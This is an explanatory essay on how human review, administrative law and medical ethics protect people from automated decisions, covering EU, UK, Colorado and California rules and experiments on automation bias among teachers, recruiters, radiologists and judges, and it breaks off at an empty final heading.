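# Human review, administrative law and medical ethics as safeguards where rules on automated decisions are missing

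## What are the human safeguards, and where do rules on automated decisions run out?

Public agencies, insurers, banks and employers use software to decide who gets a benefit, which treatment an insurer pays for or which applicant gets an interview. A decision about a person is automated when software produces it, with or without machine learning, and no human plays a meaningful part. Some jurisdictions have written rules for such decisions. Where those rules are missing, late or weak, people depend on older protections: human review of the result, administrative law (the law on how public bodies must decide) as applied by courts and tribunals, and, in decisions about care, doctors' professional duties.

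The case of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, shows where each safeguard applies. A state programme paid for an aide to visit her at home, and a nurse had set the visits at 56 hours a week. In 2016 an assessor came to ask the usual questions again. By then, the journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018, the state had started using an algorithm to set hours. The algorithm cut Dobbs's visits to 32 hours a week, even though cerebral palsy is a lifelong condition.

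The cut was an automated decision even though a person asked Dobbs the questions, because the software alone turned her answers into hours. If the software had only proposed 32 hours and a nurse had set the figure, it would have been decision support, meaning software that gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The nurse could have departed from the recommendation, which is called an override, or accepted it despite the evidence against it. The tendency to accept a recommendation despite such evidence is called automation bias, and the value of a human check depends largely on how strong that bias is.

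Human review means that a person checks an automated decision or recommendation, either before it takes effect or after someone complains. Review beforehand covers every case and requires nothing from the person affected, but the agency has to pay staff to look at each file. Review after a complaint is cheaper, but it reaches only people who learn that something went wrong, know they may object and have the strength to do so. By then, someone like Dobbs has already lost the help.

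Administrative law offers two checks on a public body. In merits review, a tribunal reconsiders the decision and can replace it with a better one, for instance by restoring a claimant's old hours. In judicial review, a court asks whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. In 2017, for example, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the new method because the agency had not given the public proper notice before adopting it, but the court did not decide how many hours anyone needed.

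The lawsuits also exposed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy, which by Lecher's account had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. An appeal that restores one woman's hours does not fix such an error. Systemic correction means fixing the rule or software that caused the error and correcting every affected case, including those of people who never complained. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, does not measure systemic correction.

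Medical ethics is relevant because clinicians are involved in many of these decisions. A doctor still owes duties to the patient when a computer has produced a figure. In the United States, doctors also work for insurers. Many insurers require prior authorization, which is approval that the patient's doctor must obtain before giving care. They also carry out utilization review, which assesses whether care is medically necessary and can take place before, during or after treatment. A doctor paid by the insurer may sign the refusal, and professional duties bind that doctor as an individual but not the company that bought the software.

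### The word "solely" in European law

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

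Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a restriction on "solely" automated decisions has no effect on many of the tools that cause outcry, because a human usually already makes the final decision in high-stakes public work such as criminal justice and child welfare. An organisation can also avoid the restriction by adding a person for show. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance, which Green quotes, requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

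SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and supplies the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to disclose what lay behind her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the agency would escape the rules by not having refused the loan itself, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

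The ruling widened Article 22 so that it can cover an automated step that comes before a human decides. How far it reaches depends on what counts as relying "strongly" on that step. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judgment does not settle harder cases, such as a lender that refuses half of its low-scoring applicants or a benefits office that treats a risk score as one of many factors.

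Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would let a company treat full automation as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change, describes it as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments then drafted their own version, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). A leaked version of the compromise appears to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI provisions on 7 May 2026, but the GDPR half was still a proposal in June. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026)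 described the two halves as having "diverged sharply".

### The United Kingdom's move from prohibition to challenge

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026).

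An employer may now let software reject job applicants without human review if it has an ordinary legal ground for handling their data. As safeguards, it must give applicants information about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention and allow them to contest the outcome. Wiggin points out that strict limits still apply to special category data, which covers health, ethnicity and other sensitive matters. Decisions about care and disability benefits often rest on health data, so the old prohibition still restricts those decisions more than it restricts hiring.

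In most other fields, Parliament has moved human review from before the decision is made to after someone complains. Four years earlier, Green had criticised that arrangement for putting the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means or the knowledge to ask for a review, and those who do ask can wait a long time for a remedy.

The new articles still apply only to solely automated decisions, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes as having "no meaningful human involvement". The Act leaves that phrase largely undefined. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour), and Article 22D lets ministers specify in regulations what does and does not count as meaningful.

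Under the ICO's older guidance, a decision did not escape Article 22 just because a human had "rubber-stamped" it. From that document and similar ones, Green found that regulators expect a reviewer to have the competence and authority to disagree with the software, to understand how it works, and to weigh everything relevant to the case, with the software's output as only one part of it. Under the new draft, as summarised by Mondaq (2026), businesses should assess the level of human involvement thoroughly and be cautious about letting a tool take final decisions when it could merely analyse candidates' data.

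That draft dates from 31 March 2026. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026) reports that the consultation on it closed on 29 May. According to the ICO's page, the text is a draft, and the older version will stay up until the ICO finalises the new one.

On the same day, the ICO published a report on hiring, based on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted by Chambers and Partners (2026), was that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions without realising that they are doing so or that the law requires safeguards. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) mentions that the employers had come forward voluntarily, so the report cannot show how common the practice is. If anything, firms that volunteer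 to talk to the regulator are likely to be more careful than the rest. A draft impact assessment published by the ICO (2026) in May also cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### The EU AI Act's postponed duties

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems on the Act's high-risk list so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The list includes software for hiring, access to public benefits, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The Act's duties apply even when a person signs off on the final decision. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation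 using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

This formally covers decision support, most of which Article 22 misses, but nobody can rely on it yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in March Addleshaw Goddard (2026) described the EU institutions hurrying to extend the deadline. After a deal on 7 May, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and the amendment entered into force on 27 July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The May deal also reset the date for Article 26(11), which requires an organisation to tell people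 when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

A job applicant in the EU whom a recruiter rejects in early 2027 because of a software ranking cannot yet invoke Article 14. She can invoke Article 22 only if the recruiter had no meaningful part in the decision, or if a court extends the SCHUFA reasoning to the ranking. Without the notice duty, she may never learn that software ranked her.

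### Colorado and California

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, and state laws vary in how far they fill the gap. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect. The governor signed its repeal and a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless it is delayed by a legal challenge from Elon Musk's company xAI that was pending in May 2026.

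The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies where a software output "materially influences" a decision about work, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. People who receive an adverse decision can ask for "meaningful human review", a phrase the legislature defined, as few others have done. The reviewer must have training for the task and the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must also consider the primary evidence, know enough about the output's purpose, limits and main factors, and not "default to the system output".

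The exceptions take back a good deal of this. A company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers subject to an existing Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data count as compliant in their insurance business. Outside employment matters, the review right does not extend to organisations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and those include health insurers and most hospitals and doctors' practices. Insurance and medical care are on the law's list of covered fields, then, and yet much of what happens in them escapes it. (The gaps in US health insurance law are a subject of their own.)

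Enforcement is also limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, companies usually get sixty days to fix a violation before any action, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the extra work, assuming it would take four-tenths of one full-time post. On 6 October 2026, the attorney general issued interim draft rules and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding and gives companies nothing to plan on. People affected by careless decisions have at least as much reason to object, because unintentional violations would not be a priority.

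The California Privacy Protection Agency completed its own rules on automated decisions in September 2025 (*CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*), and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027, the same day as in Colorado. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes. California's rules cover only businesses that have roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, hold the data of 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. They do not cover insurance or public benefits. Where they do apply, they go further than Colorado's. People get notice before the software is used, can learn afterwards how it treated their information, and can either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The choice to opt out or appeal does not apply to a hiring tool that solely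 assesses ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination.

Under a separate California law, Senate Bill 947, an employer may not discipline or dismiss a worker on the basis of an automated system alone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that an employer that relies primarily on such a system needs a human to corroborate the decision with relevant supporting information. Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026) reports that on the same day the governor signed limits on AI in patient care but vetoed two other AI bills that unions had sought to protect health workers.

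### How a nominal human opens a gap

California's privacy rules are the clearest example of how human review, though meant as a safeguard, can let a business avoid the rules. They apply only to software that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it. Under the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker, software substantially replaces human decision-making when the business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a human reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

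Suppose a large employer's software scores 400 applicants and rejects 350 of them. If no recruiter is involved, the employer owes every applicant a notice and an explanation of how the software worked. If recruiters open each file, form a view and sometimes reverse the score, it owes neither, which may be fair because a person has properly considered each application. If one recruiter just clicks through the list in an afternoon, the review fails the three-part test and the duties still apply in law. But the employer is the first to apply that test, and an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect there is anything to dispute. The same problem arises with "solely" in Article 22 and "meaningful human involvement" in the UK. In each case, the organisation holds the evidence that would show the human's role to be nominal (minutes per file, the number of overrides and what the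 reviewer could see on screen).

Legislators have tried to close the gap by looking at how much the software influenced the decision rather than whether a human was present. Colorado's law does this, as does the word "primarily" in Senate Bill 947. Human review can still affect whether such rules apply. ZwillGen notes that Colorado has no categorical exclusion for decisions a human reviews, but that a company whose reviewers check every output against the inputs and apply independent judgment might argue that the software did not "materially influence" the result.

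| Rule | What brings a decision under it | What adding a human does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision out if the involvement is meaningful; after SCHUFA, the score itself may still count | In force; proposal to amend it pending in June 2026 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement, with legal or similarly significant effects | Takes the decision out if the involvement is meaningful | In force since 5 February 2026 |
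| EU AI Act Article 14 | System on the high-risk list | Does not remove the duty, since oversight is the duty | Starts 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output materially influences the decision | Leaves it in, unless the reviewer's judgment makes the output immaterial | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Takes the system out if the reviewer meets the three-part test | Duties start 1 January 2027 |
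| California SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on the system to discipline or dismiss | Makes the decision permissible if the person corroborates it | Signed 30 September 2026 |

### Green's survey of oversight policies

All of these rules assume that real human involvement protects people. To test that assumption, Green, then at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 enacted or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two kinds of risk-scoring tool used by American courts and child welfare offices. He sorted them by what they require of the human. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict "solely" automated decisions, and twelve of those also give people a right to request human intervention afterwards. Fourteen stress that the official keeps discretion and may override the software. Seven require human input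 to be "meaningful". He did not draw a random sample, and a quarter of the documents concern those American tools, so the counts are a better guide to the range of ideas in circulation than to how common each one is in law.

Green objects that, according to most research, people seem unable to do what the policies ask. They defer to wrong outputs, and when they override, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. He also objects that none of the documents calling for "meaningful" oversight defines it. Colorado's statute has since partly met that objection, but its phrase "does not default to the system output" describes a state of mind, which is hard for an outsider to check.

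The other flaw is that if human oversight does not work, requiring it makes a poor system look safe and shifts blame from the institution to the clerk or detective at the screen. Green's example from the courts is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores the likelihood of a new arrest, because judges keep their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes sentences, in which case it must be good enough to do so, and a judge's discretion does not make it good enough.

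Blame-shifting is easiest to see in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who said on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and detectives had no say in the department's decision to use it anyway.

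Green concludes that legislators should stop relying on individual overseers and make institutions justify their systems before using them. His argument about blame holds even if reviewers perform somewhat better than he thinks, because the people who choose a system remain responsible for the choice. His empirical claim is easier to challenge. Much of his evidence on overrides comes from American judges deciding on bail, who may have their own reasons to lean towards detention, so it may not apply to a benefits officer or a doctor. He also cites a study that counts against his claim, in which staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by software that scores reports of child neglect and abuse.

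## Can a human reviewer tell when an automated decision is wrong?

Green's objection to human oversight was that people accept wrong outputs and override correct ones. A little arithmetic shows how these two mistakes combine. Suppose that software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer checks every decision, catches a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct decisions. The final error rate is then

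*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The part before the plus sign represents the errors the reviewer missed, and the part after it represents the new errors the reviewer made. Review lowers the error rate only if *e*·*d* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f*.

If software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5% wrong, a reviewer who catches 40% of the 50 errors fixes 20. But if the reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 19 new errors. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions then removes only one error overall, and the final error rate is 4.9%. If the reviewer wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions, the error rate rises to 5.85%, which is worse than no review.

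Wrong reversals matter so much because most decisions are correct to begin with. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one, so *d* has to be more than 19 times *f* for review to reduce errors. In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. An agency could check that on a sample of overrides without knowing how often its software is wrong.

The formula applies to yes-or-no decisions and gives every mistake equal weight. Wrongly refusing home care usually does more harm than granting a few hours in error, so a reviewer who reverses only refusals may do good even if the error rate rises. A bigger difficulty is that *d* is hard to measure in a real office, because nobody has a list of the wrong decisions. Experimenters solve this by planting the errors themselves.

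### Teachers who had the answer key

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers across Greece a student's exercise that had been wrongly marked 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved a 2. The teachers had a list showing which answers were correct, so they only had to count them. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

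The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the deserved one. A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3. For harsh marks, the average gap was 1.39 points under the human label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of about 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger when teachers believed that an AI had given the mark. For lenient marks, the gap was 1.94 points under the human label and 1.82 under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily produce. Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, is therefore broader than the result, because the label mattered only when the mark was too low.

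The gaps were large under both labels, even though the teachers had the answer key in front of them. The average gap equalled nearly half of the original error when a mark labelled as a colleague's was too harsh, and more than 60% of it when the mark was too lenient, under either label. Some of this may be discretion, since teachers' comments mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to depart from a strict count. Discretion cannot explain the effect of the label, though, because the researchers assigned it at random.

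It is less clear who deferred and why. The AI label made a clear difference among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the researchers could not detect one among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees or those less confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning" in the statement from Monash University. The paper's wording is more cautious, since the confidence intervals overlap for some of these comparisons. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief in the algorithm's competence. The support for that explanation is weak, because they asked about competence only after the marking, and in both versions teachers on average rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague.

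Harsh errors are the main concern for people who depend on a benefit or an insurer. If the result carries over from marks to money, reviewers may be more willing to let an error stand when software has given someone too little. Few reviewers have an answer key to check decisions against. The researchers think that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people rely on the algorithm more or prompt them to judge more independently.

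### Biases that a single file does not show

Hiring decisions can't be checked against a correct answer, and a biased system can do harm without making an obvious mistake in any one case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave people in the United States a job description, five CVs and four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. The 528 participants with usable answers came from an online panel and were not professional recruiters. Of the four qualified candidates, two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. Names and club memberships signalled race, and the researchers chose work histories that earlier raters had scored as similar in quality. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications.

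Participants saw only the CVs in the first round, then CVs with simulated AI recommendations in later rounds. Some recommendations were balanced, some favoured one group at rates the researchers had measured in real language models, and some included every qualified candidate from one group and none from the other. For well-paid jobs, participants who saw no recommendations picked more White than non-White candidates 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-White ones. When the AI showed the moderate bias found in real models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

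With three interview places and four qualified candidates, every participant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The 90% figure therefore means that nine times in ten, both qualified candidates from the favoured group got an interview, along with one from the other group.

Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants chose White candidates far less often than they did without advice.

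It is hard to call any single choice by these participants a mistake, because the four candidates in each round were about equally good. The discrimination shows up only across hundreds of choices. A reviewer who checks one file at a time has almost no chance of catching an error of this kind, however careful she is. Finding it takes statistics on many cases, which normally only the organisation that runs the system can compile.

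The setting also made it easy to go along with the AI. Participants earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and no real job was at stake. The researchers dropped 345 of the original 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate. Professionals might take more care.

In a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy unit, staff were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was programmed for fairness. The fair version reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not remove the influence of the staff's own prejudices. An earlier account from EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

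These two accounts are compatible, because staff may have followed little of the advice and still have followed the fair and the biased advice equally often. If a reviewer's overrides have nothing to do with whether the system is right, *d* equals *f*, and review improves the system only if it is wrong more than half the time. For example, a reviewer who reverses 10% of decisions at random turns a 5% error rate into 14%. The Commission's researchers compared whole systems and did not score individual decisions as right or wrong, so *d* and *f* cannot be read directly from their result. But the result suggests that professional experience alone will not make *d* and *f* differ.

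### Too much trust and too little

In earlier experiments, some participants discounted an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it still did better than the human alternative, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that people who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who did not, but still significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

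Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, looked at where human corrections go wrong. Their participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had done in a national maths test. Each got a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it first. The second group changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving what they were given. But their final predictions were slightly less accurate, missing the true result by 18.0 percentile points on average, against 17.4 for the first group.

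Participants also adjusted the model's worst recommendations less often and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the quarter with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the rest. A likely reason is that they were given the same nine facts about each student that the model used. When a student with an unpromising profile did very well, nothing in the profile suggested this would happen, so the model's worst errors looked like its ordinary predictions.

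People can follow bad advice even when they could see the right answer for themselves. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes experiments in which volunteers sorted patterns by their proportions of dark and light cells. They made almost no mistakes except on one type of pattern, where a biased AI misled them. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that incorrect AI support also swayed people judging defendants in simulated criminal cases.

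*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, found that telling people an AI can be wrong reduces how much of its bias they pick up. Afterwards, 93% of the participants who had been warned said they had noticed errors by the AI, compared with 82% of the others. But participants who noticed some errors did not necessarily catch the rest, and those who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate it as more helpful.

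Highly trained people can make the opposite mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, which is a reasonable standard but can be wrong.

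The AI's estimates matched the specialists' opinion more closely than those of 78% of the radiologists. Yet showing the radiologists these estimates did not improve their assessments on average. They did take the estimates into account, since the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. By contrast, giving them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%.

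The average did not change because gains in some cases offset losses in others. AI estimates helped when they put the probability of a disease near zero, and when the radiologist had been unsure. They did harm when they were uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident that no disease was present, which was usually correct. More evidence would not lead someone who combined it perfectly to do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

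Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner, who starts from the odds suggested by her own reading of the X-ray and adjusts them only for the information the AI adds. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own, which the researchers call automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray.

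The second mistake, double counting, can make a radiologist's decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose she sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, or odds of three to two. The AI has detected the same shadow, and its output alone would also favour disease by three to two. If she treats that output as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds and arrives at nine to four, or 69%. She should have stayed at 60%, because the output added no new information. The researchers prove that neglect alone would still leave AI help beneficial, because the radiologist would move in the right direction, but not far enough.

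General advice to trust the software less, or to trust it more, does not solve this because *d* and *f* rise and fall together. A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also overturns more correct decisions, while a more trusting reviewer does less of both.

Some experts hardly respond to a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the admissions office of a selective American university during its 2022 cycle. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that ranked applicants from 1 to 10 by their predicted chance of admission. The models disagreed on 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.4 percentage points, a difference small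 enough to be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to who was admitted. Their data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of the applicants in question were admitted, so the favourable score could still have raised an applicant's chances by as much as a quarter.

The experiment also does not show that the officers corrected bad scores. An officer who never looked at the score would produce the same result, and so would one who used it but treated a difference of a step or two as noise. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart. The university had also presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved early attention, and no score admitted or rejected anyone automatically. Wilson's participants, by contrast, saw a direct recommendation beside each candidate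 and had four minutes to decide.

### What the better reviewers knew

The Allegheny County study that Green cited against his own view is the best-known evidence in favour of reviewers. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined how hotline staff there handled reports of child abuse and neglect when the software displayed a wrong risk score. According to Lee and colleagues, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that staff in the same county also narrowed a racial gap. The difference between Black and white children would have been 20% if the algorithm alone had decided which reports to investigate, but it was 9% with staff deciding.

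Unlike the students in Sele and Chugunova's study, these screeners had information that the software lacked. They heard what the caller alleged, while the score came from administrative records. An error in the records does not change what the caller says, so a screener who hears of a serious injury and sees a low score has a reason to doubt the score.

The finding still does not prove that review reduced errors overall. Staff followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, so *d* was greater than *f*. How much greater *d* had to be for review to reduce errors depends on how often the score was wrong. If wrong scores were rare, even a good screener could have introduced more errors than she corrected.

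American bail judges also have information that the software lacks, but on the whole they use it poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) compared judges' release decisions with an algorithm's predictions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than they did. Such a model can outperform the judges if it follows their general policy without their inconsistency from case to case.

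A minority of judges outperformed the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation, and collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances. Adding these details to a model improved its predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the unsuccessful judges' decisions. The successful judges were much less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people from out of state, although an out-of-state address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this evidence suggestive because the sample is small. If the finding holds up, outside information helps only reviewers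 who can tell which parts of it matter.

Discretion can also make outcomes less fair. Albright (2019) examined a Kentucky reform that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. As Lee and colleagues report, judges overrode the default in favour of harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Discretion widened a racial gap in this case, although it had narrowed one in Allegheny County.

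Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one randomised trial in real courts, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who saw a risk assessment followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this and similar work that judges do not rely too heavily on algorithms. That is probably right for American bail and sentencing, where judges often override the algorithms' recommendations. Frequent overrides show that judges decide independently, but their decisions can still be wrong.

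Whether a reviewer can tell that a decision is wrong therefore depends largely on what she can find out that the software could not. A nurse who visits Tammy Dobbs at home can see needs that a questionnaire leaves out. A clerk who sees only the answers the software has already processed can do little more than repeat the calculation or guess. Even a reviewer with access to more information may not seek it out, depending on her workload, her pay and who gets the blame.

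### When the system is more accurate than the expert

Human review gets harder to justify as software improves. In the table, the reviewer catches 40% of errors and wrongly reverses 3% of correct decisions, however accurate the software is.

| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | Helps |
| 10% | 8.7% | Helps slightly |
| 5% | 5.85% | Harms |
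| 1% | 3.57% | More than triples the errors |

For this reviewer, the turning point is a system error rate of about 7%. The table probably overstates how well the reviewer does with better systems, because it holds *d* constant. A better system has usually stopped making the mistakes an expert would easily spot. Its remaining errors are more likely to be in cases the expert also finds hard, so *d* should fall.

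A high *d* does not by itself show that review reduces errors. Suppose an expert is wrong 20% of the time, the system is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the expert always follows her own judgment, she catches 80% of the system's errors but also reverses 20% of its correct decisions. The final error rate is then her own 20%, twice the system's. She could lower *f* by overriding only when she is very sure, but *d* would fall too. If she always defers to the system, both are zero and her review changes no decisions.

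Experts who are less accurate than a system may still know something that would improve it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much the radiologists could have added to the AI, which was more accurate than most of them. The standard score they used runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating patients with a disease from those without it. The AI alone scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its estimate with the radiologist's own reading scored 0.88. Simply showing radiologists the AI's estimate did not achieve this gain.

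The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, weighing accuracy against the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate, and few to a radiologist who does. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment, many more cases should go to radiologists who see the estimate.

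Rules that require a person to check each recommendation prescribe the arrangement that Agarwal and colleagues found was seldom the best. Their result comes from chest X-rays and a 2019 algorithm, and a stronger algorithm would probably shift more cases to the AI alone. The result does not transfer easily to benefits or hiring, where no panel of specialists can supply the right answer. Dividing cases between people and AI also requires software that gives a reliable probability for each case. A hiring tool that only ranks applicants does not show which rankings are doubtful, so an employer cannot use it to decide which files a person should read.

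## What makes a reviewer investigate instead of approving?

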